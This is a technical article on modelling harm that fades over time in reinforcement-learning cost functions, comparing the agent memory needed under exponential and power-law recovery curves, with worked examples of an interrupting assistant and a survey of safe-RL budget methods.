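# Exponential and power-law recovery from harm: how much an AI agent must remember

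## What does it mean for harm to have a memory, and why does that trouble an additive cost?

Recovery from harm is the fading of an injury, an offence or a loss of trust after the event that caused it. An artificial agent that acts over a long period, such as a robot or a software assistant, can cause many such events, and some of the older ones may still count against it. The usual mathematics for training such agents penalizes an agent at each step only for what it does at that step, so it has no natural way to represent harm that persists. How much more the agent must remember depends on how the harm fades. Under exponential fading, a harm loses the same fraction of its remaining weight at every step. Under power-law fading, that fraction shrinks over time, so the harm fades quickly at first but a small remainder lasts for a very long time.

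### Charging an agent step by step

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the situations in which the agent can find itself), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A cost function c(s, a) attaches a charge to each pair of state and action. Many researchers write rewards instead, but a cost is only a reward with its sign reversed. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the lowest expected value of

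c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later charges count for less. With γ = 0.9, a charge ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as the same charge now.

A total of this kind is an additive cost: a sum of per-step charges, each of which depends only on the current state and action. The restriction buys a great deal. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards. Then V satisfies the Bellman equation,

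V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ],

where E V(s′) is the average of V over the possible next states. The equation turns a problem about whole futures into a single choice at each state, and much of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn policies by trial and error, rests on it. Under mild conditions, as Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, point out, it also follows that the best policy depends only on the current state. If the charge at s depends on how the agent got there, V(s) no longer has a single value and the equation fails.

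Safety researchers often use the constrained MDP, which keeps the task cost and adds a second, non-negative safety cost l(s, a) whose expected total must stay within a budget d. Because the budget limits an average over many runs, a policy can stay within it and still do something unsafe on a particular run. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both note this limitation. The safety cost is also additive. Each term depends only on the current state and action, so an offence from an hour ago that the user still resents counts only if s includes it.

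### Remembered harm

Let the harm event x_t be the amount of fresh harm the agent causes at step t, with x_t = 0 for a harmless step. The age u of a harm event is the number of steps since it happened. The recovery curve k(u) gives the fraction of a harm that still counts at age u, starting from k(0) = 1. Remembered harm is then the sum of all harm events so far, each multiplied by the recovery curve at its age:

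H_t = k(0) x_t + k(1) x_(t−1) + k(2) x_(t−2) + … = Σ k(u) x_(t−u).

Cohen and Strauss (2003), in *Maintaining time-decaying stream aggregates*, studied sums of this form outside AI safety, for streams of data in which each item's contribution shrinks with elapsed time. They asked how much storage a computer needs to keep the total up to date, and an agent with a record of harms faces the same question.

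The formula assumes that harms add up, so two lapses count for exactly the sum of what each would count for alone. It also assumes that each harm fades only with its own age, so a new lapse does not reopen an old one and good behaviour does not speed up recovery.

Both are simplifications, and people plainly break them. An apology may wipe out several offences at once. A third interruption may annoy more than the first, but the model can handle this by keeping H_t a plain sum and making the charge rise faster than H_t. The formula cannot represent a repeated offence that makes the harm from earlier ones fade more slowly, because that changes the fading itself.

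### An assistant that interrupts

Suppose an assistant working alongside a user occasionally interrupts her while she is concentrating, or says something that offends her. Each lapse is one unit of harm. Her annoyance may follow either an exponential recovery curve, k(u) = 0.5^u, or a power-law curve, k(u) = 1/(1+u).

| Age of the lapse, in steps | 0.5^u | 1/(1+u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
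| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 100 | below 10^−30 | 0.0099 |

Observing the user for only one step after a lapse would not distinguish the two curves, but after ten steps the power-law remainder is about 93 times the exponential one. The gap also grows with repeated lapses. If the assistant lapses at every step for a hundred steps, remembered harm levels off at 2 under the exponential curve, but reaches 5.2 under the power law and is still rising.

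Suppose the user is typing and the assistant, which has a question, can either interrupt or wait. In one history it has behaved perfectly so far, and in the other it committed its only lapse one step ago. The state and the action are the same in both histories. Suppose also that the charge at each step is the square of remembered harm, H, so that repeated annoyance is charged extra. After the clean history, interrupting raises H from 0 to 1 and adds 1 to the charge. After the recent lapse, it raises H from 0.5 to 1.5 and the charge from 0.25 to 2.25, so the same interruption adds 2, twice as much.

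A cost function of the form c(s, a) assigns only one number here, and no single number is right for both histories. A cost of 1 is too low for pestering someone who is already irritated, and a cost of 2 is double what it should be for a well-behaved assistant's first mistake.

The recovery curve determines how long the difference lasts. When a remainder R of earlier harm is present, a new lapse adds (R + 1)² − R² = 1 + 2R. If the earlier lapse was three steps ago, the new one adds 1.25 under the exponential curve and 1.5 under the power law. After ten steps, it adds 1.002 under the exponential curve, which a designer could safely round to 1, but still adds 1.18 under the power law.

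The squaring matters in this example. If the charge were proportional to H, the new lapse would add the same amount after either history. That is one of the cases where an agent doesn't need a memory.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that safety budgets face the same obstruction. From a starting state, one action has cost 0 and another has cost 1, and both lead to the same state x. Whether a further risky action at x would exceed the budget depends on which action the agent took to get there, so no single number assigned to the risky action at x can reproduce the exact budget rule.

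### Adding a summary of the past to the state

If the charge depends on something in the past, the designer can add a variable to the state that records it, which is called state augmentation. The charge is then a function of the current, larger state. This always works in principle, because the designer can add the whole history, but the history grows with every step, so it is useful to know how small the addition can be.

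In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove gave the problem an early general treatment in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They describe a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee, but only if someone asked for coffee within the last k steps. If the state records only where the robot and the coffee are, you can't tell from it whether the reward is due. Their method writes such conditions as formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "a request occurred at some point in the past". From these formulas it automatically builds an enlarged MDP in which each state carries a label that sums up the relevant history, so standard algorithms apply.

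The language can even express a crude kind of fading. In one example, the reward is largest if the goal comes one step after the command, smaller after two steps, smaller again after three, and zero after that. A recovery curve that reaches zero at a fixed age has the same form, and a finite set of labels can handle it as long as harm comes in a few fixed sizes, but 0.5^u and 1/(1+u) never reach zero. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) continues this work on history-dependent rewards, using a logic whose formulas take graded values, whereas formulas in the older logics are only true or false.

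Statisticians call a summary that loses nothing relevant a sufficient statistic. For an agent, sufficiency has two parts, and *Approximate information state for partially observed systems* (Subramanian and Mahajan, 2019) includes both in its definition of an information state. The summary must determine the expected charge at the current step. It must also evolve in a Markov way, which for remembered harm means that the agent can compute the next summary from the current one and whatever has just happened, without the raw history.

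Remembered harm H_t always meets the requirement about the current charge, because the charge is a function of H_t. The requirement about updating is harder to meet. If harm fades as 0.5^u, the assistant can halve the old total and add the new lapse, so it needs to store only one variable. If harm fades as 1/(1+u), lapses of different ages shrink by different fractions, so the assistant can't calculate the new total from the old total and the new lapse alone.

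A summary of the past can be sufficient without recording harm. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every possible history, whereas an ordinary constrained MDP sets a limit only at the start. In their example, a process begins in one of two states, and both lead to a third, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from one starting state and 1 from the other. A policy that depends only on the current state can never take the action, so it earns nothing, while a policy that also depends on the starting state can take it half the time. The agent in their method summarizes a past of any length with two numbers, the reward and the cost it still has to deliver.

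The state size, the number of variables the agent carries to represent past harm, matters because each added variable multiplies the size of the planning problem. Planning algorithms commonly divide a continuous variable into cells, and the number of states is the product of the cell counts. One extra variable with 100 cells therefore makes the problem a hundred times larger, and three such variables make it a million times larger.

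### The spent budget as a memory that never fades

In safe reinforcement learning, the most common added variable is the remaining safety budget. Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") is the reference point for much of this work. Sootla and colleagues wanted the limit to hold on every run, with probability one, not just on average. Safety costs are never negative, so the remaining budget never grows, and the total stays within d exactly when the remainder never falls below zero. They add the remainder to the state and make the task cost infinite whenever the remainder is negative (in practice, they use a large finite number). This removes the separate constraint and makes the cost at each step again depend only on the current state and action. With the finite penalty, the Bellman equation holds for the enlarged problem.

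*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that when a budget must hold only in expectation, some policy that keeps no record of spending is optimal, though it may make some choices at random. A record becomes useful when the requirement is stricter. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) require the limit to hold even if the real environment differs from the simulator by up to an amount ρ. In their worked example, an agent that tracks its remaining budget earns 1, while an agent that tracks only the state earns at most 1 − ρ.

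Recent papers use the same variable, the remaining budget, in different ways. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), the agent rules out any action that would leave too little budget to finish safely. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* uses the remaining budget and time to set a limit on each action. The closest example to the interrupting assistant is a language model. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks a budget as the model writes a reply, and each fragment of text can reduce it. In theory, an exact solution is safe with probability one. In practice, 91.04% of the system's replies were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3. The budget covers a single reply and resets with the next prompt, so it doesn't record harm from earlier conversations.

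Within its span, a spent budget is remembered harm with k(u) = 1 at every age. The discount factor can hide this. Sauté RL stores a rescaled remainder z, with z_0 = d and the update

z_(t+1) = (z_t − l(s_t, a_t)) / γ_l,

where γ_l is a discount factor for safety costs. It looks like a fading rule, but γ_l discounts by the date of the harm, counted from the start of the run, and recovery depends on the harm's age. Take d = 5 and γ_l = 0.9. A lapse at step 0 uses up one full unit, and from then on z is a fifth smaller than it would have been after a clean start, at step 10 and at step 1,000 alike. A lapse at step 20 uses up only 0.12 of a unit. The oldest harms weigh most, the reverse of what any recovery curve would give.

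Other added variables behave similarly. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) carries a running total of cost, which only goes up. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) includes a single bit that drops from 1 to 0 at the first breach of a limit and stays there. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) comes closer to recovery, since its agent can reduce an accumulated violation, but only by doing better than the constraint requires. A step that exactly meets the constraint leaves the record unchanged, however old the violation is.

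Suppose the assistant has a budget of three lapses, commits all three in its first three steps and then behaves perfectly for 500 more. Its remaining budget is still zero, so it cannot interrupt again, even to warn the user that she is about to delete her work. By then, remembered harm is about 0.006 under the power-law curve and indistinguishable from zero under the exponential one. A budget that never recovers is appropriate for some harms. Schmid and colleagues contrast a crashed aircraft, which cannot be restored, with an office that reaches 26 °C on a summer day instead of 23 °C and only has to cool down. Irritating a user is much more like overheating the office than crashing the aircraft.

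## When does an agent need to remember past harm at all?

The interrupting assistant needed a record of its lapses because its penalty was the square of remembered harm. If the penalty is remembered harm itself, and the agent minimizes the discounted total, it needs no record, whatever the recovery curve. The designer can calculate in advance how much a lapse will add to that total and apply the full penalty when the lapse happens.

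### Charging for the whole future at once

The discounted total of remembered harm is

Σ_t γ^t H_t = Σ_t γ^t Σ_u k(u) x_(t−u).

This formula goes through the steps in order and, at each one, adds up what remains of every earlier harm. Going through the harm events one by one gives the same total. A harm of size x_s at step s contributes γ^s x_s immediately, γ^(s+1) k(1) x_s one step later, γ^(s+2) k(2) x_s the step after that, and so on. Taking out the common factor γ^s x_s leaves

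Σ_t γ^t H_t = K Σ_s γ^s x_s, where K = Σ_u γ^u k(u).

Swapping the order of the sums is valid because no term is negative, and K is at most 1/(1−γ) because k(u) never exceeds 1. K is the discounted total for one unit of harm, counted in full when the harm occurs. The term K x_t depends only on the current state and action, so the cost is additive again and the Bellman equation holds without any extra variable. Harm left over from before the run adds an amount that no policy can change.

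Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, applied the same principle to costs that arrive some steps after the action. A planner may collect a cost at a different step from the one that caused it, provided the discounting is right. Whether the cost moves earlier or later affects how much the agent must remember. *RUDDER* (2018) proves that postponing all rewards to the end of a sequence leaves the best policies unchanged, but the proof has to add information to the state so that the final reward depends only on the current state and action. Moving a cost earlier, to the action that caused it, removes the need for that added information.

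For 0.5^u, K is a geometric series that sums to 1/(1 − 0.5γ). For 1/(1+u), K is a logarithmic series that sums to −ln(1−γ)/γ.

| Recovery curve | K at γ = 0.99 | K at γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5^u | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1/(1+u)² | 1.60 | 1.64 | 1.645 |
| 1/(1+u) | 4.65 | 6.91 | none |
| 1/√(1+u) | 16.4 | 54.6 | none |
| 1 (never heals) | 100 | 1,000 | none |

As γ approaches 1, K approaches the plain sum of the recovery curve over all ages. For (1+u)^(−α), that sum is finite only if α is greater than 1. At α = 1 it grows like the logarithm of the oldest age included, and below 1 it grows like a power of that age. Discounting cuts the sum off at ages of around 1/(1−γ), so moving γ closer to 1 includes more of the tail. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the penalty for a lapse by 1% under 0.5^u and by 49% under 1/(1+u). A designer who chooses γ is therefore also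 deciding how severely to penalize slow-healing harm.

If the run ends at a fixed step, a harm can count only until then, so the penalty for it depends on the time left. Without discounting, the penalty for a lapse under 1/(1+u) is 7.49 when 1,000 steps remain (counting the present one), 2.93 when ten remain and 1 at the last step. Under 0.5^u, it stays very close to 2 until the last few steps. The agent now needs a clock, but this is not a memory of harm, because the time is the same whatever happened earlier. The penalty for offending the user is also smallest just before the end. If her annoyance will outlast the run, the designer can avoid this by applying the full penalty K throughout.

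### Budgets on the discounted total

The same factor K works for a safety budget in a constrained MDP. Keeping the expected discounted total of H_t within d is equivalent to keeping that of x_t, the fresh harm, within d/K. With γ = 0.99 and d = 10, the assistant may cause 5.05 discounted units of fresh harm if harm fades as 0.5^u, but only 2.15 if it fades as 1/(1+u).

The converted budget is an ordinary one that must hold only in expectation, so the agent still doesn't need to remember how much of it has been used. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved this in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018), even for continuous states and unbounded rewards, under conditions on the continuity of the problem and the size of its rewards. They also showed that the best policy need not randomize if every individual state has probability zero, both at the start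 and after any transition.

Their theorem uses one discount factor for both the task and the budget. Sootla and colleagues allow a different one for each. Cordiano and colleagues point out that combining a discounted cost with an undiscounted constraint can make the best policy change over time, and they add a variable that stores the current discount. K still converts the budget, using the budget's own discount factor, and the extra variable again only tracks elapsed time.

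A more serious limitation comes from discounting itself. Yu and colleagues note that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the corresponding bound on the long-run average. The two differ widely when harm fades as a slow power law. Suppose the assistant lapses once every hundred steps and harm fades as 1/√(1+u). With γ = 0.99, the discounted total of remembered harm is about 26 however long the assistant runs, but the current level of remembered harm keeps rising and reaches about 21 after a million steps. The up-front penalty is exact for the discounted objective, but that objective gives almost no weight to the harm accumulated by then.

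### When the timing of harms matters

Counting a harm's full effect up front works because the total is linear in each harm. It fails when a new harm's effect depends on how much earlier harm remains.

Under 0.5^u without discounting, an assistant that lapses at steps 0 and 1 produces remembered harm of 1, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on. If it lapses at steps 0 and 3 instead, remembered harm is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 1.125, 0.5625 and so on. Both histories total 4, because each lapse contributes 2. If the user switches the assistant off once her annoyance exceeds 1.4, she does so only in the first history.

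| Charge at each step | Total, lapses at steps 0 and 1 | Total, lapses at steps 0 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 4 |
| H² (accelerating) | 4 | 3 |
| H, capped at 1 (saturating) | 3.5 | 3.875 |
| 1 whenever H is above 1.4 (threshold) | 1 | 0 |

The shape of the charge also determines whether the agent should spread its lapses out or bunch them together. It should spread them out if the charge accelerates. If the charge saturates, it should bunch them, because another lapse does little further harm to a user who is already as annoyed as she can be. An agent that counts a fixed charge K for each lapse is indifferent between spreading and bunching, so it will get both kinds of case wrong.

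The literature on risk has the same problem with a run's total cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) controls the variance of that total, which requires the average of its square. If the running total is y and the next cost is c, the square grows by c² + 2yc. The second term depends on the past, so the method adds y to the state, along with the current discount. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, treat the general problem, where the objective can be a curved function of the total reward or some other property of its distribution. In many such problems, no policy based only on the current state is optimal, but adding one variable to the state, a running "stock" of past rewards, often fixes this. They trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and finish with any of a range of requested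 scores, with the request supplied through the stock. Both methods apply a curved function to the total for a whole run, whereas the assistant's charge applies one to remembered harm at every step, so the assistant needs a record that fades.

### Limits that hold at every step

An agent does not need to remember past harm if the limit at each step applies only to new harm. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) require the average cost of each decision to stay below a threshold, and a low cost at one step cannot make up for an excess at another. An action is safe if its own cost is low enough and it leads only to states from which the agent can continue safely. The safe actions at a given state and step are therefore the same whatever happened earlier.

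If the limit applies to H_t, the list changes. New harm can be no larger than the limit minus what remains of earlier harms. With a limit of 1.4, a lapse of size 1 is allowed only if the remainder is 0.4 or less.

Suppose that an interruption annoys the user by one unit half the time and otherwise does no harm, and that the assistant can see which happened. A rule based only on the time step must assume that every interruption did harm, so it can never interrupt at two steps in a row. A rule that also uses H_t can interrupt again immediately whenever the last interruption did no harm. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) proves that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large under a budget that must hold at every moment, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps.

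In their setting the running total of cost is a sufficient statistic, but finding the best policy is still NP-hard, because the problem contains the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The problem becomes manageable when costs come in coarse units, because the running total then takes few distinct values. Fading removes some of that advantage. After ten steps with at most one unit lapse each, a total that never fades has 11 possible values, while remembered harm under 0.5^u has 1,024. An exact table of values soon becomes too large, so the designer has to round. McMahan and Zhu's approximate method also rounds, always downwards, which can cause a small, bounded overspend.

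### When old harm makes new harm worse

An agent also needs to know H_t if the size of a new harm depends on how much earlier harm remains. Suppose a lapse causes 1 + R units of harm, where R is the harm remaining from earlier lapses. If a fraction 0.5^u of each harm remains after u steps, a second lapse causes 1.5 units one step after the first, or 1.125 units three steps after it. With a penalty of 2 per unit, the two histories now have total penalties of 5 and 4.25. K is still the right penalty per unit of harm, but the number of units no longer depends only on the current state and action.

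Drug dosing has the same structure. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023) describes doses whose effects add up and each fade by a constant factor per step, so the patient's condition depends on a series of past doses. An agent that ignores the drug still in the body cannot predict the next dose's effect. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general solution for actions whose effects last up to a fixed number of steps: the agent stores that many past states and actions. With ten original states, two actions and a delay of ten steps, storing this history produces a problem with about ten trillion states.

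Some kinds of feedback don't require the agent to remember past harm. If unhealed harm worsens at a fixed rate whatever the agent does, the total harm is still a linear function of each lapse. The designer can account for the worsening with a slower recovery curve and, as before, apply the full penalty at the time of the lapse. The agent needs memory when the remaining harm changes the effect of its actions.

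### Unknown curves and apologies

A designer can set a penalty for the whole future of a harm without knowing exactly how recovery will go. K is linear in the recovery curve, so for an agent that learns nothing about the curve during the run, only the average curve matters. A designer who thinks 0.5^u and 1/(1+u) are equally likely should set the penalty at 3.32 when γ = 0.99, halfway between the penalties for the two curves. The average can also include chance events outside the agent's control. If each harm has a 1% chance per step of being forgiven completely, the penalty under 1/(1+u) drops from 4.65 to 4.00.

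Measuring the recovery curve is harder when its tail is long. *Enhancing reinforcement learning by a finite reward response filter* (2020) describes an agent that records how its environment responds to a single action, then uses that response to reward later actions immediately. This works if the response fades out before the recording ends. At γ = 0.999, the first ten steps account for 99.9% of the total discounted harm if the harm remaining after u steps is 0.5^u, but only 42% if it is 1/(1+u).

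*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2023) gives an algorithm that learns the total value of each action without measuring the recovery curve or enlarging the state. Each action's reward arrives in pieces, and the agent sees only lump sums that mix pieces from different visits to a state. The algorithm keeps to one action per state for long stretches, so pieces from earlier actions distort its estimates only slightly. Its guarantee requires a finite bound on how much reward can spill over from any period into the time after it. For a recovery curve k(u), the corresponding quantity is the sum of (1+u) k(u), which is 4 for 0.5^u. For a power law, this sum is finite only if α is greater than 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover even 1/(1+u)², although the sum of that curve itself never exceeds 1.645.

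An apology is a bigger problem, because the agent chooses whether to make it. Suppose that apologizing one step after a lapse halves the remaining harm. At γ = 0.99 under 1/(1+u), the lapse does 1 unit of harm immediately and 3.65 later, so the apology prevents about 1.83. An assistant that has already been penalized the full 4.65 gains nothing by apologizing, and if apologizing means interrupting the user again, it will stay silent.

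The designer could pay a refund for each apology, but a fixed refund would reward the assistant for apologizing when it had done nothing wrong. The correct refund is half the remaining future cost of all earlier lapses. To calculate it, the assistant needs the record of past harm that up-front pricing was meant to make unnecessary.

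## Why does exponential fading fit into one variable when power-law fading fits into no fixed number?

Under exponential fading, the record that an apology calls for is a single number. Suppose a fraction λ of each harm survives every step. Write out remembered harm one step from now, and take λ out of every term except the newest:

H_(t+1) = x_(t+1) + λx_t + λ²x_(t−1) + λ³x_(t−2) + …

= x_(t+1) + λ(x_t + λx_(t−1) + λ²x_(t−2) + …)

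= λH_t + x_(t+1).

The bracket equals H_t, so the agent multiplies the old total by λ and adds the new harm, without storing any dates. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, each unit of remaining harm adds 1.98 to the discounted sum of harm from the present step onwards, whichever lapse caused it. An apology that halves a remainder R therefore reduces that sum by 0.99R.

### One variable restores the Bellman equation

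We assume, as in any MDP, that the current state s_t and action a_t fix the probabilities of the next state, whatever happened earlier, and that they do the same for the fresh harm x_t. The agent carries the remembered harm H_(t−1) into step t, and the new total is H_t = λH_(t−1) + x_t. The probabilities of the next pair (s_(t+1), H_t) therefore depend only on the current pair (s_t, H_(t−1)) and the action, so the pair, treated as an enlarged state, has the Markov property.

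Now take any charge f(s, a, H), however curved. Substituting λh + x for H turns it into a function of the enlarged state, the action and a chance outcome whose probabilities these two fix. Its average is an ordinary per-step charge on the enlarged state, so the total cost is additive again and the Bellman equation holds:

V(s, h) = min over a of E[ f(s, a, λh + x) + γ V(s′, λh + x) ].

The argument still holds if annoyance also changes what the user does, for instance if she is more likely to mute the assistant when H is high. The probabilities of the next state then depend on H as well, but the agent can calculate H from the enlarged state.

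For the assistant whose charge is H², the extra variable changes the decision. If the assistant never lapses again, the current and future charges on a total of H add up to 1.33H², because each charge is a quarter of the one before it, times the discount. Interrupting when the remainder is R therefore adds 1.33(1 + 2R), which is 1.33 after a clean history and 2.66 one step after a lapse. A message worth 2 units justifies an interruption after a clean history but not one step after a lapse.

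If no step adds more than one unit of harm, H never exceeds 1/(1−λ), which is 2 for λ = 0.5 and 100 for λ = 0.99, so a designer knows in advance what interval to divide into cells. One variable can track any number of harms if they all add to the same total. An assistant that must not exhaust the patience of any of its ten users needs ten variables, one for each user.

### Harms that arrive at irregular times

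Real lapses occur at irregular times. In continuous time, exponential fading gives a harm of age v the weight e^(−v/τ), where τ is the time constant. The agent stores H and the time of its last update. When a new harm x arrives after a gap Δ, the agent replaces H with e^(−Δ/τ)H + x.

Suppose annoyance has a half-life of one hour and the agent lapses at 9:00, 9:20 and 11:00. The total annoyance H is 1 after the first lapse, 0.79 + 1 = 1.79 after the second, and 0.56 + 1 = 1.56 after the third. At 11:00 the agent doesn't need to know that there were two earlier lapses. Under a power law it would, because 100 minutes shrinks a fresh harm by a much larger fraction than an old one.

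When harm flows continuously, the update becomes the differential equation dH/dt = x(t) − H/τ. In *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review*, Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2019) derive the equivalent equation for an exponentially weighted average of the past, a step called the linear chain trick. It reduces a system that depends on its whole history, and so formally has infinitely many dimensions, to two ordinary differential equations.

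### Boredom as a worked case

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) applies this recursion in machine learning to model boredom, as when a recommender plays a user the same song too often. It uses a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and collects a reward that depends on the pick. Each play adds a unit of satiation to that option, a fixed fraction of the satiation survives each step, and the reward is a base value minus a multiple of the satiation. Satiation follows the same rule as remembered harm under exponential fading, with one total per option, except that each play starts to count one step later. In the paper's experiments, the surviving fraction ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

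In this model, satiation also drifts randomly, and the recommender sees an option's satiation level only when it plays that option. The state therefore holds two numbers for each option, the effect of satiation at the last play and the number of steps since then. The expected reward depends only on a single faded total computed from these two numbers. The number of steps also matters separately because unseen noise builds up between plays.

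A one-variable memory is easy to learn from data. Liu and colleagues play one option many times in a row and fit a straight line that predicts each level of satiation from the previous one. The line's slope is the surviving fraction, and the error in the estimated slope shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n plays.

Planning is still hard because the number of reachable states grows exponentially with the length of the run. Finding the best 30-step schedule for five options took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 steps took less than two seconds and gave about as much reward. The recommender can ignore the fading rate if all the options are identical and nothing is random. In that case, always picking the option with the highest current reward is optimal, and the recommender cycles through the options.

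### Equal now, different later

Under 1/(1+u), one unit of harm now and ten units nine steps ago both give H = 1. Under 0.5^u, it takes 512 units nine steps ago to match one unit now. If the agent does no further harm, H changes as follows in the four histories.

| Steps from now | 1/(1+u), one unit now | 1/(1+u), ten units nine steps ago | 0.5^u, one unit now | 0.5^u, 512 units nine steps ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
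| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.091 | below 10^−30 | below 10^−30 |

The two exponential histories stay equal forever, so an agent loses nothing by confusing them. The power-law histories diverge immediately, and eventually the old harm's remainder is ten times the fresh harm's. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted future harm is 4.65 for the fresh harm and 20.6 for the old one. An apology that halves all remaining harm would therefore prevent 2.33 in the first case and 10.3 in the second, even though H is 1 in both.

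Storing a second number, such as the value H will have at the next step if the agent causes no more harm, isn't enough. Suppose one agent caused one unit of harm now and six units two steps ago, while another caused six units one step ago. Under 1/(1+u), H is 3 for both now and 2 for both at the next step. After two steps it is 1.533 for the first agent and 1.5 for the second, and after ten steps it is 0.552 and 0.5. In the long run the ratio approaches 7 to 6, the ratio of the total harm each agent caused. A third number would distinguish these two histories, but some other pair would match on all three.

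### The curves that a fixed number of variables can carry

Call a memory linear if it works as follows. The agent keeps n numbers. At each step it replaces each of them by a fixed weighted sum of the old ones plus a fixed multiple of the new harm, and H is a fixed weighted sum of the n numbers. Such a memory exists exactly when the recovery curve obeys a recurrence of order n, in which each value is the same weighted sum of the n values before it:

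k(u+n) = d_1 k(u+n−1) + d_2 k(u+n−2) + … + d_n k(u), for every age u.

The curves that obey such a recurrence are sums of exponentials, each possibly multiplied by a polynomial, though they can differ from that form at a limited number of early ages.

A single unit of harm with none after it shows why the recurrence is necessary. H then follows k(u), and the same n × n matrix of weights updates the n numbers at every step. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the nth power of such a matrix is a weighted sum of its lower powers, so k obeys a recurrence with the same weights. Liu and Xiu (2026), in *Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems*, prove the continuous-time counterpart: any weighted sum of n quantities that evolve linearly obeys a differential equation of its own, of order at most n.

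The recurrence is also sufficient, because the agent can store n forecasts of H. These are the values H will take now and over the next n − 1 steps if the agent does no more harm. At each step, the agent moves every forecast up one place and fills the last place from the recurrence. For a new harm x, it then adds k(0)x to the first forecast, k(1)x to the second, and so on.

Suppose 80% of an offence halves at every step and the other 20% loses 1% per step, so the fraction left after u steps is k(u) = 0.8 × 0.5^u + 0.2 × 0.99^u. An agent can track this exactly with two variables, one total for each rate. *Polynomial-exponential decomposition from moments* (2016) gives the general count, which is one variable for a plain exponential and d + 1 for an exponential multiplied by a polynomial of degree d.

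### A table that gives the number of variables

In 1881 Leopold Kronecker found a test that gives the smallest possible n. *Solvability of the Hankel determinant problem for real sequences* (Bakan and Berg, 2016) gives a modern account of it. The test uses a table with k(i+j) in row i and column j, both counted from 0. Each entry is how much a unit harm of age j will count i steps from now, so the table converts a list of past harms into the whole future course of H. The state size needed is the table's rank, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The top-left corner of the table is shown below for each of the assistant's two curves.

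| | 0.5^u, age 0 | 0.5^u, age 1 | 0.5^u, age 2 | 1/(1+u), age 0 | 1/(1+u), age 1 | 1/(1+u), age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 step ahead | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 2 steps ahead | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

Under 0.5^u every row is half the row above it, so the rank is 1. The rank is finite exactly when the determinants of the square corners are all zero beyond some size. A zero determinant means that some row of that corner is a combination of the others. For λ^u the determinants are 1, 0, 0 and so on.

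For 1/(1+u) the table is the Hilbert matrix, a standard example in numerical mathematics. Its determinants are 1, 1/12, 1/2160, 1/6,048,000 and so on, and none of them is zero. The reason also explains what a power law is made of. The average of p^u over all p between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1+u). For any weights v_0, …, v_n that are not all zero, it follows that

Σ v_i v_j / (1+i+j) = the average of (v_0 + v_1 p + … + v_n p^n)² over p between 0 and 1.

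The right-hand side is positive, because a polynomial that isn't identically zero has finitely many roots. A zero determinant would make the left-hand side zero for some choice of weights, so no determinant is zero. The other power laws (1+u)^(−α) are also averages of p^u, with unequal weights on the values of p, and the same proof covers them. Each of these power laws is a blend of infinitely many exponentials, and none is a finite sum of them. The determinants shrink very fast, though, which suggests that a few exponentials can approximate these curves closely.

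For a run of known length, tracking power-law fading exactly takes a finite but large number of variables. Halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, the 500 past harms affect the 500 values of H still to come, and the table that connects them has full rank. Exact tracking therefore takes 500 variables at that point, half the number of steps in the run.

### The same result from the speed of fading

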